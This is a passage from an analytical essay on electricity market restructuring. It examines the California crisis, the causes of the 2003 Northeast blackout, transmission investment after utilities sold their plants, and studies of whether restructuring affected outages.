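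*Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power*, published by the Cato Institute, makes the more basic objection that plants also have fixed costs to recover, so a price above running costs does not prove market power. That is correct, but when a competitive price rises that high because capacity is short, all available plants should be running at full output. The objection therefore depends on whether the idle units were broken, which is disputed.

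Price caps also did some damage. The operator lowered the limit from $750 to $500 in July and to $250 in August. At $250, the dirtiest gas turbines near Los Angeles, about 400 megawatts in total, could no longer cover their fuel and permit costs. Suppliers also knew the operator would pay more than the cap in an emergency. Joskow and Kahn think some stopped offering power in advance, hoping for a better price at the last minute, which probably created more emergencies.

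### Ownership or contracts?

Divestiture did matter, because the utilities would have had no reason to idle their gas-fired plants if they had kept them. They bought more power than they sold and could not raise retail prices. Selling the plants created companies with thousands of megawatts of capacity and, in most cases, few commitments to deliver power at a fixed price.

California could have kept the sales and still avoided much of the harm by requiring each buyer to sell most of a plant's output back to the utility at a fixed price for several years. Withholding would then have been far less profitable, and the utilities would not have had to buy so much power at $175 and resell it at $60. The lack of contracts therefore seems to have caused more of the avoidable harm than separate ownership did. Contracts would not have filled the Northwest's reservoirs or lowered the price of gas, and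 about two-fifths of the rise in spending would have happened even in a perfectly competitive market.

The effect of selling power in advance depends on the kind of contract. Joskow and Kahn's critics pointed out that AES had sold a great deal in advance and still had many outages. But AES had in effect rented its plants to another company, Williams, which decided how much they produced and kept the gains from high prices. Under that contract, Williams had the incentive to withhold power instead of AES. Only a promise to deliver a set quantity at a set price would have removed that incentive.

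The timing of contracts also matters. When the state tried to sign contracts during the crisis, it could not get prices anywhere near the average cost of production, according to Lave and colleagues. They suggest contracts that last for the life of a new plant, which builders would have to compete for before construction. A shorter contract is a weaker substitute for common ownership, because a generator whose contract is about to expire can gain from high prices while it negotiates the next one.

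## Did restructuring cause the 2003 Northeast blackout?

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company that still owned power plants, transmission lines and local distribution utilities. California's utilities, by contrast, had sold most of their gas-fired plants before that state's electricity crisis. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. It cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some Americans waited four days for power to return, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, and manufacturers' shipments in Ontario fell by 2.3 billion Canadian dollars.

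Separate ownership of plants and wires therefore can't explain how the blackout started. Other parts of restructuring might have contributed, by pushing utilities to cut costs or by making it less clear who was responsible for the grid.

### What FirstEnergy owned

FirstEnergy was the parent of seven distribution utilities in Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and it balanced supply and demand across northern Ohio from its own control room. It owned the high-voltage lines that failed first, except for one end of one line, which belonged to a neighbour. It also owned the power plants that Cleveland depended on most, including Eastlake and the Perry nuclear station. Different subsidiaries held some of this property, but the same shareholders ultimately owned all of it. FirstEnergy would be the integrated utility in the flood-wall example.

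Restructuring had added an outside supervisor. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), since renamed the Midcontinent ISO, was FirstEnergy's "reliability coordinator". It was supposed to watch the wider region and help in emergencies, while FirstEnergy ran its own part of the grid. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, had a different coordinator, PJM.

### The afternoon of 14 August

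The day was hot but not extreme, and demand on FirstEnergy's Ohio system peaked more than 1,100 megawatts below its record. But Cleveland was short of nearby plants. The Davis-Besse nuclear station had been out of service since March 2002 on the regulator's orders, and one Eastlake unit had broken down the day before. Nearby plants matter because they supply reactive power, which supports the grid's voltage and does not travel far over busy lines. FirstEnergy had also taken four or five capacitor banks, another source of reactive power, out of service for routine inspection, which utilities normally do outside the peak season.

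From 1:13 pm, a FirstEnergy operator phoned plants to ask for more voltage support, but didn't ask any to produce less ordinary power so they could supply more reactive power. Common ownership is supposed to make that kind of trade-off easy. At 1:31 pm Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt unit, shut down automatically as its operator tried to raise its reactive output. The grid could still withstand the loss of any one line or plant, but FirstEnergy now had to import more power, and nobody there checked what another failure would do.

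Shortly after 2:14 pm the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled without warning. The main server failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working. The operators took the silence to mean nothing was wrong. When AEP phoned to report that a line between the two companies had briefly failed, the operators saw no sign of it on their screens and did not pursue it.

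Over the next hour FirstEnergy lost four major lines.

| Line | Time of failure | Load as a share of emergency rating | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 3:05 pm | 44% | tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 3:32 pm | 88% | tree |
| Star–South Canton | 3:41 pm | 93% | tree |
| Sammis–Star | 4:06 pm | about 120% | overload |

Power lines sag as they heat up. The first three lines to fail were all within their emergency limits, but they sagged into trees that had grown into space FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and at 3:39 pm the smaller lines around Akron began to fail too. At 3:42 an operator finally told the technicians that something seemed seriously wrong.

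MISO could not see the problem either. Its state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the grid from scattered measurements, stopped working properly at about 12:15 pm because its data did not show that a line in Indiana had failed. An analyst corrected the error, but forgot to switch the program back to its automatic schedule and went to lunch. When MISO's staff noticed, the program still would not work because its data also omitted a failed line in southern Ohio. It was fully back in service at 4:04 pm, two minutes before the cascade. MISO's computers received signals that switches had opened on FirstEnergy's system, but did not link them to a particular line. MISO learned of the 3:05 failure only that evening.

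By about 3:46 pm the only remedy left was to cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout, though it warned that by 3:46 even this might have been too late. The 1,500 megawatts were more than a fifth of local demand but only 2.4% of the demand lost in the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting off customers in this situation. Its operators never declared an emergency, and nobody at MISO, PJM or AEP called for cutting off customers.

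When the Sammis–Star line failed, power surged onto neighbouring lines. Protective relays responded to the heavy flows as if they were short circuits and disconnected line after line. With the routes from the west cut, power for Cleveland and eastern Michigan flowed the other way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The Northeast then separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too few plants running to meet its demand. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

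Common ownership left FirstEnergy with a weak incentive to prevent the blackout. Even if its whole Ohio system had gone dark, about four-fifths of the lost demand would have been elsewhere. An operator who cuts off local customers also gets blamed for it, even though most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines. On the day, though, the greater obstacle was that FirstEnergy's staff did not recognise a possible emergency until about 3:45.

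### Power trading and merchant plants

Long-distance trading, which critics of restructuring often blame for the blackout, contributed little to the load on the Cleveland–Akron lines, although it sent more power across the grid than its designers had planned for. The Task Force examined records of actual trades and found that at 3:05 pm, only 10% of the load on these lines came from trades in which FirstEnergy was neither buyer nor seller. The share was highest on Star–South Canton, at 18%. After that line failed, cancelling every such trade would have reduced the load on Sammis–Star by only 4%. Lighter loads would not have reliably saved the other three lines, because the trees were already too tall. Long-distance flows did affect where the cascade went and how fast it spread.

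Some people also blamed independent power plants for supplying too little reactive power. Separate ownership does create this risk, because a plant may have to sell less ordinary power to produce more reactive power. Knowledge Problem's *Getting Reliability* uses reactive power as a test case for its argument that reliability should be part of the market. The Task Force thought the criticism was misplaced, because a plant's contract determines what it has to supply and grid operators are responsible for arranging enough. The generating units that were unavailable to Cleveland that afternoon also belonged to FirstEnergy rather than to independent companies.

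### The official finding

*The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada, 2006) reports that the Task Force concluded restructuring was not a cause of the blackout. The Task Force was more guarded in Recommendation 12. It stood by its list of causes and argued that the disturbance would not have happened, or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's system, if everyone had followed the existing rules. But it acknowledged that it had not been able to study competition and growing power flows thoroughly.

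The finding depends partly on what counts as a cause. The investigators looked for failures by organisations that had a duty to prevent trouble, and they found four groups of them:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the Cleveland–Akron grid was.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not know what was happening on their own system.
- FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines.
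- The reliability coordinators did not give FirstEnergy effective help.

A policy that had weakened incentives years earlier would not appear on such a list, even if it had contributed to every item. Elsewhere in its report, the Task Force observed that utilities had become less willing to invest in transmission reliability when it brought in no revenue. *Reliability-Based Competition* (2004) reports that some observers, because the blackout had started in MISO's region, still questioned whether competitive wholesale markets were compatible with a highly reliable grid.

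Recommendation 12 called for the two governments to commission an independent study of restructuring, competition and reliability. It suggested comparing the effects of wholesale competition across regions and examining why companies were building so few transmission lines. In response, the two departments invited ten papers, held workshops in Washington and Toronto in September 2005 and collected public comments. The departments said this fulfilled the recommendation.

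PULP (2006), a New York group that represents low-income utility customers, objected that the governments had commissioned no independent research and that the papers reached widely differing conclusions. The objection is fair. Contributors included staff of PJM and of the industry's own rule-making body, both of which the investigation had criticised, as well as committed opponents of restructuring. Collecting their opinions could clarify the disagreement but was no substitute for measuring reliability in different regions, so the question that the Task Force had left open remained unresolved.

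### Cost cutting and lost expertise

Three power engineers, Casazza, Delea and Loehr, wrote the harshest of the papers, which called restructuring the "ultimate root cause" of the blackout. They argued that competition had made companies put profit ahead of reliability. They said that companies cut spending and staff, that managers without technical knowledge replaced those who had it, and that the industry forgot the lessons of earlier blackouts.

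FirstEnergy's history fits the claim about forgotten lessons well. In June 1994 one of its predecessors had to cut off customers in Cleveland to prevent a voltage collapse, and an executive described the area's limits in 1996 testimony. Another predecessor had normally kept voltage at 95% or more of its intended level. Around 1998 FirstEnergy dropped the tighter limits, and by 2003 it allowed voltage to fall to 90%. The Task Force found no trace of the earlier problems in the company's recent planning studies. AEP also warned FirstEnergy in January and May 2003 that losing certain equipment could cause serious voltage problems.

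These changes came as restructuring was spreading, but also as FirstEnergy was taking over from its predecessors, and a badly managed merger could have had the same effect. The Task Force noted that federal regulators had reviewed utility mergers mainly for their effects on finances and rates.

There is less evidence that cost cutting contributed to the blackout. FirstEnergy had last made a major update to its control-room computers in 1998, the alarms had failed before, and its operators had never practised emergencies on a simulator. But the company had already decided to replace the computer system. It cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. A consultant for the investigation found that its tree management was about average, but considered the average inadequate.

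Near the Star–South Canton line, investigators found the stump of a fourteen-year-old tree in the middle of the cleared strip. The tree must have taken root around 1989, before Congress opened the wholesale market in 1992. If crews kept to a five-year trimming cycle, they had left it standing at least twice. This suggests that the neglect began before competition, though later cost-cutting could have made it worse. Trimming was also easy to neglect without competition, because it was an expense that earned no return. Showing that restructuring reduced trimming would require FirstEnergy's budgets over many years, or a comparison with utilities in states that did not restructure.

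### Who was in charge?

José Delgado of American Transmission Company, which owns transmission lines in the Midwest, made a narrower argument. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada, he argued that the move to competition upset the old bargain between utilities and their customers, and that nobody made clear who was now responsible for reliability.

MISO's role that afternoon supports this. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for dealing with a problem near their shared boundary. The southern Ohio line that disrupted MISO's state estimator was in PJM's territory. It had failed at 2:02 pm, but MISO's staff believed it was working until they phoned PJM about an hour and a half later. The companies also disagreed about how much power the Sammis–Star line could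 carry. FirstEnergy set its emergency limit at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076.

Confusion of this kind weakened the backup to FirstEnergy, but it does not explain why FirstEnergy itself failed. Industry rules made the company primarily responsible for keeping the grid secure in the area it operated, and nobody else was supposed to trim its trees or repair its alarms. Better help from MISO might still have mattered, because about forty minutes passed between the loss of the first power line and the point when load shedding may have become useless. But MISO would have had to persuade FirstEnergy, which had few remote-controlled switches, to cut off a large part of Cleveland and Akron on an ordinary summer afternoon.

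Delgado's point seems to be a stronger argument against incomplete reform than against separation itself. In New York and New England, each region's independent operator balanced supply and demand itself, so a single body had both the information and the authority. In the Midwest, MISO had to coordinate 37 separate control areas, and the Task Force thought MISO's limited authority arguably made reliability harder to manage from day to day. The cascade still reached New York despite the simpler arrangement there, but by then no operator could have stopped it by hand.

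### Earlier blackouts and voluntary rules

Phillip Harris of PJM argued that the same failures had caused blackouts long before wholesale competition. Two earlier blackouts partly support his argument. The 1965 blackout cut off 30 million people in the Northeast after a relay disconnected a line in Ontario. Operators had not known the setting at which the relay would act. Lightning started the 1977 blackout in New York City, but one of the lines lost afterwards had sagged into a tree.

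Trees also helped start two large blackouts in the West in 1996, after the 1992 law but before independent companies produced much of the country's electricity. So failures like FirstEnergy's can happen without restructuring. Harris's examples cannot show whether restructuring made them more common. That would take counts of blackouts over many years, such as those by Yu and Pollitt.

David Nevius and Ellen Vancko of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's rules, argued that the grid can run reliably under any demands if everyone follows those rules. NERC identified seven violations on 14 August, four by FirstEnergy, two by MISO and one shared by MISO and PJM. One rule required operators to make the grid secure again within thirty minutes of losing a line. FirstEnergy did not try to do this after a line failed at 3:05, because its operators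 did not know about the failure. But the next line failed 26 minutes later, so even a company that met the thirty-minute limit could have acted too late.

Some of the rules were also too weak. NERC had no standard for keeping trees away from lines, and it let each company choose its own voltage limits. The regional council that should have questioned FirstEnergy's limits was run by its member utilities, and its staff received FirstEnergy shares as part of their pension plan. The Task Force found no sign that the staff favoured FirstEnergy, but the council had not independently reviewed the company's limits.

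Nevius and Vancko also don't explain why companies would follow rules that nobody could enforce. Since 1968 NERC had relied on peer pressure and shared self-interest. The Task Force wrote that recent changes in the industry had altered incentives and responsibilities so much that voluntary compliance was no longer adequate. This is probably the best case for an indirect link to restructuring, because companies that had begun to compete had less reason to spend money for their neighbours' benefit. But it is a general judgement, and the investigators did not trace any of FirstEnergy's decisions to competitive pressure. Until Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, NERC could not fine any company for breaking its rules, whether or not the company owned both plants and wires.

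## Did investment in the wires fall after the power plants were sold?

Investment in US transmission lines fell for a long time, starting decades before utilities sold their power plants. After the 2003 blackout, many people in the industry thought the country had built too few lines, and some blamed restructuring. They argued that a company without power plants has less to gain from a new line.

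### Who gains from a new line?

An integrated utility planned its plants and lines together. After restructuring, according to *Maintaining transmission adequacy in the future*, these decisions were "being fragmented and dispersed among a variety of entities". Brennan (2005), in *Alleged Transmission Undersupply*, gives the example of a growing region that will eventually need two new plants, owned by different companies, and one line big enough for both. A separate grid company has to choose the line's size before it knows when, or whether, the second plant will be built. In theory, the right charges for using the line would get both plants built on time. Brennan doubts that anyone could set those charges without knowing the generators' costs in detail.

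Investors can also build a merchant line, which has no regulated income and earns the difference in price between its two ends. Suppose power costs $30 per megawatt-hour in one region and $60 in another, and every 40 megawatts of new line narrows the gap by $1. A line of L megawatts then earns

L × (30 − L ÷ 40) dollars per hour

The owner earns the most, $9,000 an hour, at 600 megawatts, when the gap has shrunk to $15. At 800 megawatts it would earn only $8,000, so it would stop at 600 even if enlarging the line were free, although another 200 megawatts would cut the cost of generating electricity by $2,500 an hour. Merchant investors also wanted high returns. ENR's *Cash-Starved Grid Will Need Investment* reports that states had allowed an average return of 11.6% on transmission, while Trans-Elect, an independent owner of lines, considered 14.5% to 15% acceptable for new construction.

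Owning plants can make a new line more or less attractive to a company, depending on where the plants are. Suppose the 600-megawatt line raises the price by $7.50 per megawatt-hour at the cheap end and lowers it by the same amount at the expensive end. A company selling the output of 1,000 megawatts of plants at the market price would gain $7,500 an hour if the plants were at the cheap end and lose $7,500 an hour if they were at the expensive end. Brennan also takes seriously the second possibility, that an integrated company may hold back new lines to keep out competitors.

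Most wires companies earn a regulated return on what they spend, so they do not depend on price gaps. Their incentive to build depends on whether that return is high enough and whether regulators will approve the line. Approval is hardest for lines that cross state borders, regardless of who owns the power plants.

### When did transmission investment fall?

Transmission investment declined from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Investment in electricity transmission infrastructure shows steady increase* (2014). Hirst's *U.S. Transmission Capacity* (2004) finds that annual investment by investor-owned utilities, adjusted for inflation, fell by an average of $83 million a year between 1975 and 1999, then rose by $286 million a year until 2003. Utilities sold or transferred most of the divested plants between 1997 and 2002, so investment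 fell while they owned both plants and wires and recovered as they were separating the two.

The decline in transmission capacity relative to peak demand gives critics of restructuring a better case. Hirst calculates that this ratio fell by 0.9% a year from 1982 to 1992 and by 2.1% a year over the next decade. Congress opened the wholesale market in 1992, and uncertainty about the coming reforms may have discouraged utilities from building lines. In the eastern grid, operators held back or cut power trades to protect lines about 300 times a year in 1998 and 1999, and almost 2,000 times in 2003. But growth in trading could have caused much of that increase even if utilities had kept building at the old rate.

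Brennan suggests that part of the decline may have corrected earlier overbuilding. Utilities would have built too many lines if regulators had once allowed returns above the cost of capital, and a lower ratio would then do no harm. Neither explanation is well established, and Hirst could not say why investment had recovered.

The recovery continued, with transmission investment rising from $2.7 billion in 1997 to $14.1 billion in 2012. The Energy Information Administration attributes the increase to several causes, including new wind farms, higher material prices, a 2005 law passed in response to the blackout, and restructuring itself. The agency's *Grid infrastructure investments drive increase in utility spending over last two decades* (2024) puts transmission spending at $27.7 billion in 2023, nearly triple the 2003 figure after adjusting for inflation. According to Hale (2026), investor-owned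 utilities and independent transmission companies plan to invest about $138 billion in 2026–2028.

These totals combine utilities that sold their plants with utilities that kept them. They rule out a general collapse in investment after restructuring, but they cannot show how much the utilities that sold their plants would have invested if they had kept them.

### Wires investment after divestiture

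*Restructuring the Rate Base* (Cicala 2022) compares 44 utilities that divested plants with 79 that did not, using their annual accounts from 1993 to 2009. Because the divested utilities were larger and charged higher prices, Cicala's main estimates match each one with the five utilities closest to it in total capital, among those within 500 miles that did not divest. Cicala then uses difference-in-differences, comparing the growth in wires capital at the divested utilities with the growth at their matches and attributing the difference to divestiture.

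Nine years after divestiture began, the average divested utility held $0.45 billion more in transmission and distribution capital than the $4.7 billion the comparison predicted, a difference of 9.5%. The difference built up through higher investment each year, and about $0.4 billion of it was in distribution. By 2009 the divested utilities together owned about as much capital, in nominal dollars, as they had in 1993, even though they had given up most of their power plants.

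Cicala's explanation is that cheaper power lets a utility invest more capital without raising its regulated price. If lower wholesale prices cut a utility's costs by $20 million a year and its permitted return is 10%, it can add $200 million of capital at the same price, ignoring depreciation. A regulator who worries mainly about price increases may allow this, and shareholders then receive as returns the money that customers could have saved.

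Divestiture strengthened this incentive in two other ways. Utilities that sold plants to unrelated buyers had cash to invest. The wires were also now their only source of regulated returns, so a company that wanted to maintain its earnings had to expand its wires business.

The evidence is much stronger for distribution than for transmission. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the extra distribution capital seen after nine years (p = 0.005), and the estimates change little when Cicala matches utilities in other ways. For transmission, the main estimate is an extra $4 million of investment per utility each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$16 million to +$24 million. That interval includes a fall large enough to matter, since the average divested utility in the matched group had $680 million of transmission capital in 1997.

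Cicala also warns that having only 123 utilities in a diverse country limits how precise the estimates can be. Some of the 44 moved plants to an affiliate, so the result does not always reflect a change of ultimate owner.

Cicala did not measure outages, and more capital does not necessarily reduce them. The money may have paid for long-delayed upgrades, or for equipment that customers did not need. A utility could also cut back on tree trimming and buy more poles, which would raise its investment even as its service got worse.

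### Did distribution become less efficient?

Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt (2008) studied running costs in *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution*. They gave each of 73 distribution utilities an efficiency score for every year from 1994 to 2003 by comparing its use of inputs with that of the best performers. Divestiture had no significant effect on these scores overall, but efficiency fell by a large and statistically significant amount where state commissions had ordered divestiture. Kwoka and Pollitt published a later version with Sergici in 2010.

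Cicala objects that this work leaves out capital, which makes up most of the cost of a distribution system. A company that spends more on repairs because it has postponed replacing old equipment would look inefficient, just like one that has become wasteful. The ranking also depends on the model. In Triebs and Pollitt (2015), *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures*, the estimated effect of separation is positive in most versions.

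Even if Kwoka and colleagues are right, their result does not support the claim of underinvestment. A lower score means that a utility used more inputs for the same output, so neglecting maintenance would have raised its score, at least until the equipment began to fail. Together with Cicala's findings, this suggests that the risk after divestiture was that customers would pay too much for distribution, and there is little sign that companies underfunded it. Capital investment in distribution has since grown across the country, whether or not utilities own plants, and reached $50.9 billion in 2023, up 160% in twenty years.

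### Ownership separation in Europe

European governments worried more about the opposite problem, that a company owning both plants and a grid would refuse to build lines that would let in competitors. The European Commission therefore encouraged these companies to sell their transmission grids, a policy called "ownership unbundling". In Germany, E.ON and Vattenfall sold their grids in 2010, while RWE and EnBW kept theirs in separate subsidiaries.

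*Ownership unbundling and investment in electricity markets* (Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt, 2013) studied 16 European countries from 1998 to 2008. It found that higher retail prices led to more investment later, and that countries faced a trade-off between the savings from common ownership and the benefits of competition. This supports the argument that separation has a drawback. But the study combined investment in plants, transmission and distribution, so a fall in the total doesn't necessarily mean that fewer lines were built.

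Brunekreeft (2008), in *Ownership unbundling in electricity markets*, modelled the costs and benefits of full separation for Germany's grids and assessed the effect on interconnectors, the lines to neighbouring systems, separately. This distinction makes sense because a grid owner that also owns power plants may be willing to strengthen local lines but reluctant to build a line that brings in cheaper power to compete with its plants.

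### Why utilities build mostly local lines

American federal policy makes transmission a fairly safe investment. The 2005 law required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to offer incentives for building it. Joskow (2024), in *The Expansion of Incentive (Performance Based) Regulation of Electricity Distribution and Transmission*, explains that FERC has used targeted rewards to encourage owners to invest and to join system operators. Otherwise it relies mainly on formula rates, which pass the owner's costs through to customers with little delay. Joskow criticises these rates for giving owners little reason to control costs, but for the same reason owners have little reason to underinvest.

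FERC's planning rules have favoured smaller projects. Order 1000, issued in 2011, required utilities to plan together within regions and opened some regionally funded lines to competing developers. A utility that builds a local line avoids both the bidding and arguments with other utilities about who should pay. The R Street Institute's *Comments on Anticompetitive Regulations in the U.S. Electric Power Industry* (2025) describes a Florida utility that designed a 176-mile line just below the regional threshold so it could count as local. R Street, a think tank that favours competition, also criticises state laws that give the existing utility the first right to build.

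The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) finds that companies built, upgraded or rebuilt about 85,000 circuit-miles of line between 2016 and 2024, and that existing local utilities did 98% of it. Two-thirds of the total was at 69 or 138 kilovolts, the lower end of the transmission range. Much of this work replaced ageing lines or met local reliability needs, so it was not necessarily wasteful. Construction of the longest-distance, highest-capacity lines has fallen. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), which campaigns for more transmission, counts 888 new miles at 345 kilovolts or above in 2024, compared with nearly 4,000 in 2013.

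The department's annual averages for 2016–2024 do not show that regions with integrated utilities built more local transmission than other regions. We would expect them to have built more if separate ownership discouraged it.

| Region | Usual ownership | Spending per MWh of demand | Circuit-miles per TWh of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | separate | $5.30 | 6.2 |
| New England | separate | $9.00 | 3.7 |
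| Midcontinent ISO, north | integrated | $4.60 | 5.1 |
| Southeast, without Florida | integrated | $0.94 | 1.2 |
| Florida | integrated | $1.10 | 0.53 |

The comparison is crude. Growing demand drove much of the building in Texas, and old equipment drove much of it in New England. Construction costs also vary with the terrain, and the integrated Midwest built far more than the integrated Southeast. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that companies neglect local transmission because they own no power plants.

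### The missing lines between regions

The department's cost data, which are incomplete, show about $190 million a year spent on lines between regions, out of a national total of $13 billion. More of these lines would often be valuable, because wholesale prices differ between regions. Prices in Texas and neighbouring regions differed by an average of $31 to $48 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2023, depending on the link.

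This shortage began before restructuring. Joskow (2004), in *Transmission Policy in the United States*, traces it to an industry of many small integrated utilities regulated by separate states. These utilities connected their networks to help each other in emergencies, but seldom to buy cheap power from far away. Hirst likewise found that few of the projects planned in the early 2000s crossed regional boundaries. Restructuring increased the need for lines between regions by encouraging long-distance trade, but gave nobody clear authority to plan them and divide the cost.

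Integrated companies can also lose money when these lines are built. R Street cites a study of stalled links between the Midcontinent ISO and the Southwest Power Pool, two markets where most utilities still own plants. The links would have saved roughly $2 billion in 2022, but four utilities would have lost $1.3 billion in revenue. Selling the plants would remove that reason to oppose the links, but it would not settle which customers should pay for them.

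Planning inside regions has improved more than planning between them. The Midcontinent ISO recently approved $21.8 billion of lines in a single round, and FERC's Order 1920 of 2024 requires regions to plan at least twenty years ahead. The Niskanen Center's *2025 didn't close the transmission gap and 2026 won't either without change* (2026) lists several long links that are also going ahead, including the New England Clean Energy Connect, which carries hydroelectric power from Canada.

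## Do customers of restructured utilities lose power more often?

Nobody has answered this question convincingly. Utilities that sold their power plants later invested more in their local wires, but that does not show whether their customers lost power less often. Very few studies separate the effect of selling plants from the effects of the accompanying reforms. Most studies compare whole states or countries, and their results differ even on whether reliability improved or worsened.

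### Comparing states and countries

Leung, Tsang and Tsui (2019) provide the main statistical evidence that restructuring made supply less reliable. They compared American states over time and linked a larger share of independent power producers to less reliable electricity.

A simple comparison of this kind would prove little, because a state with poor reliability might have invited independent producers in to fix it. Leung and his co-authors therefore used an instrument, a third factor that changes the share of independent producers but should not affect outages in any other way. Their instrument was membership of a regional wholesale market. The method divides one change by another:

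effect of independent producers = change in outages after joining ÷ change in independent share after joining

If joining a market added 10 minutes to yearly outage time and raised the independent share by 20 percentage points, each point would account for half a minute.

The paper's weakness, conceded in a footnote, is that its reliability data begin only after 2000. Many plants had changed hands by then, and independent producers' share in the restructured states was about to decline. Joining a market was therefore associated with a smaller independent share, which the paper calls the "wrong" sign. It argues that market membership still works as an instrument because it is significantly correlated with the independent share.

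That defence is not enough, because the regional market itself could have reduced outages. If the bottom of the fraction is negative and the answer is positive, the top must be negative too, which seems to imply that outages fell in states that joined a regional market, compared with other states. The method attributes this improvement to the fall in independent generation. But a regional operator also pools spare plants, plans new lines and watches a wider area, and any of these could affect outages whoever owns the plants.

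Independent producers' share is also a poor measure of divestiture because it rises whenever a new company builds a wind farm. Leung et al. suggest that separate companies coordinate less well, citing research on how integrated airlines respond to weather emergencies. But most outages start on local wires, which independent producers do not run.

In *Does Liberalisation cause more electricity blackouts?*, Yu and Pollitt (2009) studied Europe, Asia and Latin America. They searched a news database for 1998–2007 and identified 481 small blackouts in 69 countries or locations from 10,920 articles. They left the United States out of this count because it had more than 28,000 articles, and studied blackouts affecting over a million people separately. They gave each country one point for privatising electricity, one for setting up a wholesale market and one for creating a regulator.

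The study found that the score had no significant effect on the number of reported blackouts, but the estimates are imprecise. Countries with all three reforms had about 0.25 more reported blackouts a year than countries with none, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 fewer to 0.85 more. The average country had only 0.7 a year, so the interval includes a doubling.

One figure in their regression table also conflicts with their summary. Countries with one reform had 0.75 fewer blackouts a year than countries with all three, with a standard error of 0.31. Unless the table contains a misprint, that difference is statistically significant. But countries with no reforms or two reforms had blackout rates much closer to those of the fully reformed group, so the result isn't strong evidence against liberalisation.

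Yu and Pollitt also followed 15 countries that adopted their first reform during the period. Reported blackouts rose from 0.18 to 0.50 a year, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. News coverage also grew, from 3,049 relevant articles in the database for the first five years to 7,871 for the next five. In Europe, reported blackouts doubled, and those with no stated cause rose from 6 to 30, which could easily reflect more reporting. In Asia and Latin America, the totals hardly changed.

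Newspapers are a poor source for this purpose in other ways. An article may not say how many people lost power or for how long, so a small outage can count as much as one that affects half a city. Reporters also usually give the immediate cause. They blamed poor maintenance for only 15 of the 481 blackouts, but a journalist writing the same day would rarely know whether a failed transformer had missed an inspection. The score is also limited, because none of its three points measures whether one company owned both the power plants and the wires.

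New Zealand offers a more direct test of ownership. In 1998 it forced distribution companies to separate from the rest of the electricity industry. *Ownership Unbundling in Electricity Distribution* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2008), which describes New Zealand as the only country to have done this by then, found that costs fell and service quality improved. *Revisiting electricity liberalization and quality of service* (Nepal, de Carvalho and Foster) also found that the split contributed to fewer and shorter interruptions. But a 2019 assessment that also covered the Netherlands, which forced a split from 2009, concluded that network quality had not improved in either country.

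The New Zealand law covered the whole country, so researchers cannot compare the reformed local companies with unreformed ones. Anything else that changed around 1998 could explain the improvement. Still, these studies do not support the fear that a separate wires company will let its network decay.

### Winter storms as a test

The R Street Institute argues that competition makes electricity more reliable. Its report *Electric Paradigms* (Giberson and Hartman, 2023) sorts the states into three groups. Eighteen are traditional, with integrated monopolies and no regional market. Nineteen are hybrid, with monopolies that trade in a regional market. Thirteen, plus the District of Columbia, are restructured.

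They concede that restructuring makes no notable difference to outages caused by damage to local wires. Their argument is about power plants and the high-voltage grid, which they say cause well under 1% of customer interruptions. That share may be larger, since Eto and colleagues attribute at least 92% of interruptions to distribution, leaving up to 8% for everything else.

Some of their evidence comes from an index of disturbances across the whole grid, so it can't be used to compare the three groups. The index stayed roughly level from 2018 to 2022, as the risk from transmission fell and the risk from generation rose. Restructuring changed generation most, so the rise in generation risk hardly supports it, but the index can't show which kind of owner was responsible.

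The rest of the case relies heavily on two winter storms, which accounted for the seven worst days of those five years. During Storm Elliott in December 2022, integrated utilities in several southeastern states cut power to customers. PJM, whose territory is mostly restructured, avoided this, partly because customers there voluntarily reduced demand by up to 7,000 megawatts. The southeastern utilities also imported a lot of power from PJM and the Midcontinent ISO. But integrated utilities dominate the Midcontinent ISO, so those imports are better evidence for regional markets than for separate ownership.

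The other storm caused the Texas disaster of February 2021, in a state that Giberson and Hartman consider a model of restructuring. They reply that most of the core problems there were unrelated to restructuring and that competitive plants failed less often than monopoly utilities' plants. Even if they are right, two storms that hit different regions with different equipment cannot show which system is generally more reliable. Critics of restructuring could emphasize Texas and supporters the Southeast.

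### Weather, trees and frozen prices

A fair comparison has to allow for everything else that affects outages, starting with the weather. Larsen, LaCommare and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Changes in the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System*, estimated how strongly such factors matter. Working mainly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they collected records from 195 utilities for 2000–2012, covering about 70% of US electricity sales. They related each utility's yearly figures to its weather, network and spending. With major events included, they found these links with SAIDI, the average customer's minutes without power:

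| Difference | Change in SAIDI |
|---|---|
| Average wind speed 5% above normal | +56% |
| Average wind speed 10% above normal | +75% |
| Precipitation 10% above normal | +10% |
| Underground share of lines 10% higher | −14% |

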